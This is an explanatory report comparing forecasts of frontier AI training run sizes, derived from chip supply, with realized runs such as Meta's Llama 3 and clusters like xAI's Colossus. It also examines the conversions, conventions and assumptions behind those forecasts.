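# Frontier AI clusters and training runs compared with what chip-supply forecasts predicted

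## From chip supply to training run: the chain of conversions

The number of specialized chips a company can get limits how large an AI training run it can do, so some forecasters predict the size of future runs from chip production. They estimate how many chips the industry will make, then multiply by the share one company can use, the share of those chips that goes into a single model, how long the training lasts and how efficiently the chips work. By the end of 2026, several companies had disclosed enough to check such predictions. For instance, Meta had described the run behind its Llama 3 model, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built the Colossus cluster in Memphis.

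The size of a training run matters because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use, as Erben, Negele and colleagues noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre. Chips are easier to count. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, and three companies make most of their memory. Leaders at most major AI companies have said that they want more chips than they can buy. Estimating the size of training runs from chip supply depends on that shortage, because if a company had idle chips, world production would be little help in estimating the size of its next run.

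A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100 was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same kind of work. One multiplication or addition is a FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 can reach about 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros).

A training run is the computation that produces one model. The chips process a batch of text in parallel, then exchange results and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers learned during training) before starting the next batch. This exchange requires a fast network, and a group of chips connected by one is called a cluster. A site, meaning a data center campus, may hold one cluster, several, or only chips that serve finished models to users. A company's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents, across all sites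 and uses.

### The formula

The chain from world supply to one model has six factors:

training FLOP = chips in use × speed per chip × lab share × run share × duration × utilization

Erben and colleagues give a shorter version with four: the number of GPUs in the run, their peak speed, the duration and the utilization. Four are enough once a developer has disclosed the cluster. A forecaster has no such number and must derive it from world supply, which is what the two shares are for. Lab share is the fraction of the world's AI chips that one developer can use. Run share is the fraction of that developer's compute that goes into one training run. With round, invented numbers the calculation goes like this:

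| Factor | Unit | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | chips | 4 million | 4 million chips |
| Speed per chip | FLOP/s | 1e15 | 4e21 FLOP/s |
| Lab share | fraction | 10% | 4e20 FLOP/s |
| Run share | fraction | 25% | 1e20 FLOP/s |
| Duration | seconds | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 8.6e26 FLOP |
| Utilization | fraction | 40% | 3.5e26 FLOP |

Each row can introduce error. Fewer chips are in use than have been sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, counts chips that are ready for installation, and some of those take more time to come online. Most of its estimates have 90% intervals that span a factor of about two. The date of the count also matters, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* hub. If the stock in use grew at that pace,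 counting it six months too late would inflate the prediction by nearly 60%.

A lab's share counts the compute it uses, whether or not it owns the chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives the examples of OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic, which rents from Amazon. Counting chips by owner would greatly understate both labs' shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also distinguishes use from ownership.

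The share of a lab's compute assigned to a run has to be paired with the period that share covers. In the invented case, the run takes a quarter of the lab's chips for 100 days, which is only 7% of the fleet's yearly capacity. A run that used a quarter of the year's compute would be 3.65 times as large. The estimate also depends on which training phases count as part of the run. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of data and then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts. Dean guessed that OpenAI in 2024 split its training compute about 60 to 40 between pretraining and later training. For a model with that split, a figure that leaves out the later phase is 40% too low.

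The formula also leaves out the limit set by cluster size. The hypothetical run needs 100,000 chips working together, and the lab may have no cluster that large. If its largest cluster has 60,000 chips, the run shrinks to 2.1e26 FLOP, no matter how many chips the lab rents elsewhere. Dean applied this reasoning to OpenAI in 2024. He estimated that OpenAI used an average of 250,000 H100s over the year but had only about 100,000 in one cluster, with links to its other data centers probably too weak for a larger run.

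It is debatable how strict this cap is. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, count chips as a single machine only if they are on one contiguous campus, but they acknowledge that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have trained large models across several campuses. A training run can also use only part of a cluster. Meta pretrained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 GPUs of a 24,000-GPU cluster, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

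### H100-equivalents and precision

Chips differ in speed, so forecasters usually express them as H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. But a chip's peak speed depends on whether it stores each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits make the numbers less precise, but as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. NVIDIA (2022) rated the H100 at about 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 2e15 in the 8-bit format FP8.

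Sources differ in which of these ratings they use. Epoch AI compares chips in its sales database by peak 8-bit operations, because it believes major labs now train in 8-bit formats. Pilz and colleagues rank clusters by 16-bit speed. Dean multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives an H100 about the same score in 8-bit and 16-bit formats. The choice hardly matters for most pairs of chips, because most chips run twice as fast when the number of bits is halved.

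The A100, the H100's predecessor, shows how the choice of number format can matter. NVIDIA listed the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers, so it counts as 0.31 of an H100 when both chips are compared at the same bit width. But the A100 has no FP8 mode, so an A100 training in 16 bits counts as only 0.16 of an H100 training in FP8. A million A100s are therefore 310,000 or 160,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the convention. Epoch AI describes such conversions as approximate because chips also differ in memory and software, though it considers them most accurate for training.

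The estimate also depends on numerical precision, even when every chip is an H100. The hypothetical run of 100,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization comes to 3.5e26 FLOP at the 16-bit rating and 6.9e26 at the 8-bit rating, with the same chips, electricity and duration. Dean puts one projected run at 2e28 FLOP, or 4e28 at FP8 precision.

Specification sheets can also overstate a chip's speed in ordinary training. The Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit work, marked with an asterisk because the figure applies to "sparsity", a mode for models in which half the parameters are zero. The rating for ordinary dense training is half that, 989 trillion. Because 1,979 trillion is also the correct dense rating for FP8, readers may not notice when it is wrongly used for 16-bit training.

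Developers usually don't report which format they used, so outsiders often can't tell, and Pilz and colleagues could not determine when 8-bit training became widespread. The Chinese lab DeepSeek did report its format. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes V3 as the first large open-source model trained with FP8, with a relative accuracy loss below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. Even for V3, the factor of two is an upper bound on the gain, because DeepSeek mixed formats and any arithmetic left in 16 bits runs no faster.

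### Utilization

No training run reaches its chips' peak rate of computation, because the chips wait for data from memory, for each other, and for calculations that must happen in sequence. Utilization, or MFU (model FLOP utilization), is the rate of useful training operations divided by the peak rate. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3. Utilization can still be low on newer hardware. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the average includes warm-up after restarts.

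Utilization percentages, like H100-equivalents, depend on a convention. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) divides by the peak for the precision in use, whereas *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak. An H100 performing 800 trillion useful operations per second in FP8 would have 40% utilization by the first definition and 81% by the second. Some engineers also compare throughput with the speed a chip can achieve in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a single H100 throughput figure as both 56% of the theoretical peak and 70% of the achievable peak. Others count every operation the hardware performs, including calculations repeated to save memory. A run on 6,144 Google TPUs, which *MLSYSIM* (2026) uses as a reference case, had 57.8% utilization by that count and 46.2% when counting only useful operations.

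A utilization figure is reliable only when applied to the peak speed used to calculate it. A forecaster who takes 40% from a 16-bit run and multiplies it by an 8-bit rating is also predicting that real throughput doubles, which may be right.

### Scoring a prediction

The overshoot factor is the predicted size of a training run divided by its actual size. A value of 2 means the prediction was twice the actual size, and 0.5 means it was half.

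Where possible, the realized size of a training run should be calculated from the model's parameters and training tokens rather than from the chips. Each token (a word or part of one) takes about six operations per active parameter, two to process the token and four to work out the corrections to the model. Training compute is therefore about 6 × active parameters × tokens. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, Erben and colleagues get 3.8e25 FLOP this way and 4.06e25 with a more detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

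Without such disclosures, outsiders estimate training compute from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilization. If they and the forecaster both assume 40% utilization, their figures for that step will match even if the true value was different, so the comparison doesn't test that part of the forecast. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, according to earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite. An overshoot factor of 1.5 on a poorly documented run may therefore just be measurement error.

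A single score can also flatter. Because the steps multiply, each has its own overshoot factor, and the product of these is the factor for the whole chain. Here is the invented prediction again, beside an equally invented outcome:

| Step | Predicted | Realized | Overshoot factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | 4 million | 5 million | 0.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1e15 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Lab share | 10% | 5% | 2 |
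| Run share | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Duration | 100 days | 80 days | 1.25 |
| Utilization | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Whole chain | 3.5e26 FLOP | 3.5e26 FLOP | 1 |

The total is exactly right only because the errors in four of the six steps happen to cancel. If the lab later spreads its chips over more projects, so that its run share falls to the predicted 25%, and the other errors stay the same, this method will overshoot by a factor of two.

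The full split requires a realized value for every step, which companies rarely provide. If a developer discloses only the number of chips in the run, supply, lab share and run share merge into one step. In the table, that step would show 100,000 chips predicted and 125,000 realized. The resulting ratio of 0.8 is fairly close to 1, but it hides the large errors in the two shares.

### Ceilings, forecasts and calculations after the fact

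Many published figures look like predictions of a training run but aren't. Epoch AI's 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030 examined what was technically feasible, not whether companies would pay for it. The study estimated that 1.5 to 2 million H100s would ship in 2024, enough for a run of 6e27 FLOP. That figure is the largest run the supply would permit. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, two million H100s would need about 87 days to complete it, with no chip doing anything else. Only a larger run would disprove the estimate, so it could still be correct if the year's largest run were a hundred times smaller.

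A forecast describes a training run that someone expects to happen, and it can be too high or too low. Dean's supplement makes forecasts of this kind by giving each model in the AI 2027 scenario a training period and a total compute in FLOP.

One can also test a forecaster's assumptions on an earlier case. Epoch AI's study assumed that one lab might hold 10% to 40% of data center GPUs and use about 80% of its compute for training. Anyone can multiply 2023 H100 shipments by those shares and compare the result with a 2024 training run. A bad fit suggests that an assumption fails for that period, but a good fit is much weaker evidence, because whoever does the calculation already knows the answer when choosing a point in each range, a date for the chip count and a number format.

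A prediction can be tested only against disclosures made after it. Epoch AI's study used Llama 3.1's 16,000-GPU cluster as its baseline for power, and cited Meta's reported purchase of a quarter of major companies' H100 shipments in 2023 when setting its range for lab share. Its agreement with Meta on those points is therefore built in. Pilz and colleagues projected the size of future leading clusters by starting from Colossus's 200,000 chips in March 2025 and multiplying by 1.6 each year. Their method matches Colossus in March 2025 by construction, so it has to be tested on later projections, such as 320,000 chips for March 2026.

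A disclosure invalidates the test of a forecast only for the steps that use the disclosed information. A forecaster who knew how many chips a cluster held, but not what its owner would train there, could still be wrong about the run share, the duration and the utilization.

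## Llama 3's 16,000-GPU run against the H100 supply of 2023

In 2023, large training runs were usually compared with that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March without disclosing the chips or compute used to train it. Outside estimates ranged from 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, gave about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days and a total of 2.15e25 FLOP. Those figures imply utilization of about 42%, or about 34% if the run used 25,000 A100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, 20,000 A100s are about as fast as 6,300 H100s, and by the end of 2023 several companies reportedly had many times that many H100s.

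### A supply estimate from before the H100

Lohn and Musser (2022) used chip supply to estimate how long training runs could keep growing. They wrote their paper, *AI and Compute*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, before Nvidia announced the H100. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Lohn and Musser estimated that data centers received 35 million accelerators each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend continued, they calculated, a single run would need every accelerator in every data center for three years by December 2025.

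Their assumptions put that run at about 1.6e30 FLOP, but they described it to show that it couldn't happen, so it shouldn't be scored as a prediction. They predicted that the trend would break, and it did. The trendline passed 8.6e25 FLOP at the end of 2021, and two and a half years later Meta's largest run was less than half that size. But the trend broke long before the chips ran out, so the break doesn't test the supply estimate.

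Lohn and Musser's estimate that Nvidia shipped 28 million data center GPUs a year was about 11 times too high, judging by a report cited by Epoch AI that puts 2022 shipments at 2.64 million. They assumed that data centers took the same share of Nvidia's units as of its revenue, though they noted that data center chips cost more than most. The error hardly changes their conclusion, because a quantity that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in less than a year.

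The paper also estimated the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, at no less than 3.9e25 FLOP, or 1.8 times the later estimate. This figure came from scaling laws (formulas that relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance) and the assumption that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3. The paper then converted the total into 7,600 GPUs running for a year. The figure is almost identical to Llama 3's total, but this is a coincidence, since Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters. The paper therefore contains no run size derived from chip supply to compare with Llama 3's.

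### Where the H100s of 2023 went

By the end of 2023, Nvidia had shipped 650,000 H100s to major technology companies, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study. A quarter of them, or 162,500, reportedly went to Meta. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Meta and Microsoft had each bought as many as 150,000, and Google, Amazon, Oracle and Tencent 50,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Omdia's figure for Meta is 23% of 650,000, so the reported quarter may be the same estimate rounded, and the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

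Palazzolo showed Omdia's breakdown to chip experts and AI practitioners, who thought it looked directionally accurate (*All I Want For Christmas is GPUs*). DIGITIMES (2023) gave a different breakdown in August 2023, expecting Microsoft to take 44.2% of the year's high-end AI servers and ranking Meta third, behind Google. Its figures imply a share for Meta of at most 21%, and probably much less. But they count servers rather than H100s, and include those that Google built around its own TPUs.

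The quarter is also a share of shipments to a list of large buyers rather than of Nvidia's total production. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a forum post, puts total production in 2023 at around 1 million H100-equivalents, which would make Meta's 150,000 GPUs 15% of the total. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024, and applied the same share to 2023 with more uncertainty. A forecaster who multiplied total production by the reported quarter would have given Meta 250,000 H100s, about 100,000 too many. The calculation below avoids this mistake because both of its numbers cover the same group of buyers.

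In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and that all its chips together would have the computing power of almost 600,000 H100s. In March, Meta (2024) repeated both figures and described two new clusters of 24,576 H100s each.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, took the 350,000 as purchases for 2024 alone, on top of the previous year's 150,000. Zuckerberg's wording fits a year-end total better. So does a later Omdia estimate, reported by Fortune (2024), that Meta bought about 224,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) in 2024, which would bring the two-year total to 374,000. But if the total was 350,000, some 220,000 H100-equivalents would have had to come from chips other than H100s and Meta's older GPUs, which The Next Platform guessed were worth only about 28,000 H100s. Epoch AI noted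 in 2026 that Meta never confirmed it had met the goal. The dispute matters little for Llama 3, which was already in training in March 2024, before most of that year's deliveries.

### What Meta disclosed about the run

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the Llama 3 family, has 405 billion parameters. Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens and released it in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the run used 8,192 GPUs in one configuration and 16,384 in two others. Utilization was 43% of the 16-bit peak with 8,192 GPUs and 41% with 16,384. It fell to 38% in a late stage that taught the model to handle longer documents.

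Meta also published a record of failures over 54 days of the run. Training stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unplanned stops. One broken GPU can force the whole job to restart. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

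These disclosures allow two calculations of the run's size:

- From the model and its data: 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens = 3.8e25 FLOP.
- From the chips: 16,000 GPUs × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 72 days × 40% utilization = 3.9e25 FLOP.

The first figure agrees with the total that Meta published. The second does too, but it may not be an independent check. The 72 days come from Epoch AI, and dividing 4e25 FLOP by the speed of 16,000 GPUs running at 400 trillion FLOP/s each, as Meta reported, gives 72.3 days. If Epoch AI calculated the duration this way, the second figure would have to agree.

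GPU-hours provide a better check. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose tables include later models, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is 78 days on 16,384 GPUs, or longer if part of the run used only 8,192. Meta's 3.8e25 FLOP spread over those hours comes to about 35% utilization. This is lower than the reported 38% to 43%, by about as much as one would expect if the GPU-hours include time lost to restarts. A forecaster who applied 40% utilization to the total days would therefore have been about 15% too high on this step, a small error compared with the others.

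Both calculations cover pretraining only. Meta then refined Llama 3 with methods simpler than large-scale reinforcement learning and gave no compute total for that phase.

### The later shares applied to 2023

Epoch AI's study derived its 80% training share from a simple argument about how labs should divide compute between training and serving. With that figure, and Meta's reported quarter as the lab share, the prediction is:

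650,000 H100s × 25% × 80% = 130,000 H100s

Meta used at most 16,384 GPUs, so the prediction of 130,000 was about 8 times the actual number. The overshoot is similar in FLOP, because 130,000 H100s would perform about 3.2e26 FLOP in 72 days at 40% utilization. Even if the lab's share were 10%, the low end of Epoch AI's range, instead of the reported 25%, the prediction would be 52,000 GPUs, more than three times the number in the run.

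This calculation applies Epoch AI's assumptions to an earlier year, so the mismatch is not a failed forecast. Epoch AI published the assumptions after Meta had described the run, and never used them to calculate a figure for 2023. The calculation shows how poorly the assumed shares would have described an ordinary lab at the end of that year.

Simple extrapolation of training compute would have come closer. Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.15e25 FLOP would have grown to about 1.4e26 FLOP in the 16 months between its release and Llama 3's, which is 3.6 times what Llama 3 used. This comparison may slightly overstate the error, because the trend describes the industry's largest runs and Meta's may not have been the largest of its time.

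The GPUs drop out of the calculation at several points:

| Group of H100s | Number | Share of Meta's reported 2023 total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported shipments to Meta in 2023 | 162,500 | 100% |
| Available to the run, on an 80% share | 130,000 | 80% |
| Meta's two large clusters | 49,152 | 30% |
| The cluster that trained the 405B model | 24,576 | 15% |
| Most GPUs used at once in the run | 16,384 | 10% |

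### Why the run was so much smaller

Some of the H100s may have arrived too late for the Llama 3 run. On November 27, 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) wrote that Meta was still expected to receive its 150,000 by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware, Omdia expected sales of H100s and A100s to exceed half a million in the fourth quarter alone, and Epoch AI notes that newly sold chips can take weeks or months to come into operation. Other H100s shipped earlier. Guru3D's *Omdia's Estimate of Nvidia's H100 Compute GPU Shipments in Q2* reported that more than 300,000 shipped in the second quarter, possibly including the version for China.

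Late delivery can explain only part of the gap, a factor of 3.3 at most. By March 12, 2024, Meta was using both of its large clusters, so it had at least 49,152 working H100s while Llama 3 was in training. Even if it had no others, 80% of these would be about 39,000 GPUs, or 2.4 times the number in the run.

The missing GPUs may instead have been delivered and put to other uses, such as ranking posts. Meta runs AI models hundreds of trillions of times a day across its products. According to sysdesign-wiki's *How Meta trains large language models at scale* (2024), a summary of a post by Meta's engineers, the company had until recently trained many small recommendation models and was only then moving to a few very large jobs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes more generally that Meta's AI lab can use only part of what its parent company owns. If Meta's language-model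 developers could use only the two large clusters, their lab share was 7.6% of the 650,000 H100s, not 25%.

No source gives the division of Meta's GPUs among training, recommendation and serving for 2023 or early 2024. The Next Platform assumed that Meta's announced fleet was for training but could not tell whether it also included chips for serving. It seems very likely that recommendation and serving took a sizable share.

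The evidence on cluster size is much better. Meta's largest known cluster held 24,576 GPUs, and the 405B model trained on that cluster alone. This limit alone lowers the prediction from 130,000 GPUs to 24,576, a factor of 5.3 out of the total factor of about 8 between the prediction and the actual run.

At that size, the cluster's network already limited communication between GPUs. Meta arranged the GPUs in eight pods of 3,072, all in one building. Every GPU could communicate at full speed within its pod, but the network between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to communicate across pods at full speed at once. Meta therefore adapted its software to keep traffic inside the pods where it could. In Meta's first tests, its large clusters achieved 10% to 90% of the ideal communication speed, while small clusters exceeded 90% without adjustment. Engineers raised the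 large clusters above 90% by changing how they placed jobs and routed traffic.

A run on 130,000 GPUs would have needed several buildings. Patel and Nishball estimated in June 2024 that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts, and wrote that no single data center building had room for a new installation of that size. At the same rate, 130,000 would need nearly 200 megawatts. Failures would also have been more frequent. If they rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, Meta's record implies an unexpected stop about every 23 minutes.

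Spreading the same model over more chips also leaves them idle more of the time. Meta divided the model into 16 consecutive stages, so that each group of GPUs worked like an assembly line. It split each batch of 2,048 text sequences among 128 such groups, giving each group 16 sequences. With eight times as many GPUs and the same batch, each group would have only two sequences, too few to keep 16 stages busy. Meta could have enlarged the batch or the model, but that would have meant designing a different run.

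A larger run was still possible. Patel and Nishball described a major firm, unnamed, that trained across separate groups of GPUs linked by slower networks. The cluster limit was partly Meta's own decision, since it built two equal-sized clusters with different network technologies to compare them. A forecaster who knew the state of Meta's data centers in early 2024 could have used 24,576 GPUs as a practical cap, but could not have worked out that figure from chip shipments alone.

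The run still used only two thirds of the cluster. Meta gave no reason, but one may be that the batch's 2,048 sequences divide evenly among 128 groups and not among the 192 that would have filled the cluster. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models over InfiniBand, the network technology used in the other cluster. This shows a weakness in using 80% as the largest run's share of a company's GPUs. A company can put 80% of its GPUs into training but divide them among several models at once.

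The sources indicate that Meta chose the model's size to fit its compute budget, so model size, the remaining candidate explanation, does not account for the budget. Meta started with 3.8e25 FLOP and used small test runs to work out which model size would make the best use of it. The result was 402 billion parameters, and Meta settled on 405 billion. Meta did not explain how it had set the budget.

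Data may have played a part in that decision. In Meta's fitted formula, the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53. By that formula, a run with eight times the compute would need about three times as many tokens, or roughly 50 trillion. Meta had collected about 15 trillion, which was as large as any training dataset known at the time. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held around 500 trillion tokens, but Meta would have had to gather and filter more of that text or repeat the text it had. Meta did not say that a shortage of data limited the run, so this is only a plausible reason.

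Other AI developers, like Meta, ran well below what their chips allowed. Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, reportedly bought as many H100s as Meta in 2023. Yet in June 2024 Patel and Nishball found that every model released since GPT-4 had used roughly the same amount of training compute as GPT-4, around 2e25 FLOP or somewhat more. OpenAI had used most of its additional compute for smaller models that were cheaper to serve, and had only just begun training a larger one.

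## The 2024 forecasts from chip production and power

By June 2024, OpenAI (with Microsoft), xAI and Meta were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs, about six times the number used to train Llama 3. Three publications that summer tried to quantify what would follow. Patel and Nishball calculated what one such cluster could do, Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated cluster growth to 2030, and Epoch AI, the only one of the three to start from chip production, estimated the largest training run that the supply of chips and power would allow.

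### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 9.9e19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in FP8. Patel and Nishball wrote that its peak was 31.5 times that of the cluster that trained GPT-4, but they compared the new cluster's FP8 speed with the old cluster's 16-bit speed. In 16-bit arithmetic, the new cluster would be about 16 times as fast. They wrote that labs were reaching up to 40% utilization in 16-bit and 35% in FP8 on very large models. They calculated from the FP8 figures that a 100-day run would use 6e26 FLOP, while the 16-bit figures give 3.4e26 FLOP.

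The servers would cost more than $4 billion and the electricity only about $124 million a year, but few places could deliver enough power. An H100 draws 700 watts, the rest of its server adds 575 watts per GPU, and storage and network equipment add roughly another 10%. Patel and Nishball were tracking more than 15 construction projects with room for a cluster of this size.

The GPUs would have to sit in several buildings, with slower connections between buildings than within them. Patel and Nishball described one design with four "islands" of 24,576 H100s, each as large as one of Meta's clusters. The network between islands has a seventh of the capacity of the network inside them. Engineers can work within this limit by dividing the work according to how much communication it needs. The eight GPUs in a server share the arithmetic of each layer of the model, servers in the same island hold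 successive layers, and the islands process different data, so they only have to exchange corrections to the parameters.

Failures were the other expected problem. Even if each GPU's network link lasted five years on average, the first of 100,000 would fail about 26 minutes into a run. Meta's record with Llama 3 implies a similar rate at that scale, about one unplanned stop every 30 minutes, counting failures of every kind. If the run restarts from a copy of the model saved every 100 steps, one failure can waste 229 GPU-days. Copying the model's current state from the memory of other GPUs cuts the loss to about four GPU-days. Patel and Nishball wrote that most leading labs already did this, and they expected that without it, a 100,000-GPU cluster would spend more time restarting after optical link failures than training.

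The 6e26 figure is an upper limit for one cluster, since it assumes that all the GPUs work on one model for the full 100 days. The article also forecast that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be running by the end of 2024. xAI's Colossus reached that size in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's record of the largest AI data centers. This was an easy forecast, made a few months ahead about a cluster already under construction.

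### Aschenbrenner's ladder

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, looked much further ahead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* gives the size of the largest training cluster every two years:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions |
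| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion |

Every row after the first follows from a single assumption, growth of half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Aschenbrenner applied the growth rate of training compute to the number of chips. Training compute can grow faster than the number of chips, because a developer can also train for longer. According to Epoch AI, training runs had been getting 20% longer each year. If that continued, clusters could grow by a factor of only 2.6 a year and still keep training compute on Aschenbrenner's trend. The 2026 cluster would then have about 480,000 H100-equivalents instead of a million.

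Aschenbrenner's projections depend little on chip supply. He thought power was probably the biggest constraint and chips a smaller one, since AI chips used less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production. He expected the clusters to get built mainly because companies would pay for them if AI revenue kept growing. He also thought the United States had enough natural gas to power them.

He separately estimated chip shipments at 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and tens of millions in 2026. That looks too high. He assumed that Nvidia would ship about 5 million data center GPUs in 2024, but many of these were much slower than an H100. By late 2025, only about 15 million H100-equivalents had reached customers over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. This doesn't affect the ladder, because none of its rows depend on shipments.

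The ladder is a forecast of what companies would build, and Aschenbrenner allowed for some delay. In another chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called a hundredfold increase in compute over GPT-4 "very likely" by the end of 2027, a year later than in the table.

For 2026, Aschenbrenner forecast a cluster of a million H100-equivalents using 1 gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and 760,000 in late May 2026. Epoch projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million in July. The record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, almost exactly the forecast pace of tenfold every two years. The record for power doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, or about fivefold every two years. Aschenbrenner had assumed a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which was too low for the H100s of 2024 and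 didn't allow for later chips being more efficient.

These figures are for whole sites. Epoch AI cautions that one site may run many jobs at once, so a campus could have a million H100-equivalents without using them all on one model.

### Epoch AI's route from packaging to FLOP

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. Its estimate for chips starts with two constraints, packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC uses a packaging process called CoWoS to join each processor to stacks of this memory. It could package 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023, expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024, and planned to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. The memory was nearly sold out until 2026, and forecasts of its longer-term growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year. Processor supply was much less tight, since two million H100s would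 take only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips.

Epoch AI projected from these plans that GPU production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, which compounds over six years to 5-fold growth at the low end and 64-fold at the high end. It also assumed that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's, making them nine times as fast after six years, and that older chips would stay in use.

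It then estimated how many of the world's chips one training run could use. It assumed that a single lab would have 10% to 40% of them, that about 80% of the lab's compute would go to training, and that a run would last two to nine months. In the median case, 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one run of 9e29 FLOP, which would take about 130 days at 8-bit speed and 40% utilization. The full range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents and 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP.

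The study uses "100 million" both for the number of H100-equivalents a single run can use and for the number the whole industry would have to make to support a run of 2e29 FLOP. Such a run would need nearly 20 million H100-equivalents for six months, so if one lab could get at most a fifth of world production, production would have to reach about 100 million.

The lab share came from estimates of who held chips at the start of 2024. Epoch AI put the world total at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents and the largest holding, Google's, at 400,000 to 1.4 million. Its best guess for Google's share was 33%. If 80% of Google's chips went to training, the largest run could use 26% of the world's chips, with a range of 16% to 40%. That range doesn't quite match the lab share of 10% to 40% given elsewhere in the study, which becomes 8% to 32% when multiplied by the same 80%.

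### Why 80% for training

The argument for the 80% has two steps. First, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a lab should use about as much compute for training models as for inference (running them for users). A lab can often keep a model's performance the same while using ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, for instance by training a smaller model on more data. If it uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, switching to 10 for each would cut its total from 101 to 20. When the two trade off at this rate, an equal split uses the least compute.

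OpenAI seemed to use similar amounts of compute for training models and for running them, if it trained one model a year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that its models generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model used around 10 trillion tokens, at about three times the compute per token, so it took as much compute as generating about 30 trillion tokens.

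The second step adds growth in training compute. Suppose training and inference each take 1 unit in 2029. If training compute grows fourfold a year, training in 2030 takes 4 units while serving the 2029 models still takes 1, so training's share is 80%. (Epoch AI's explanation mentions three quarters on the way to 80%, which would follow if the 4 units included inference.) The share would be 67% if training compute doubled each year and 50% if it didn't grow. Growth has not been steady from model to model. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

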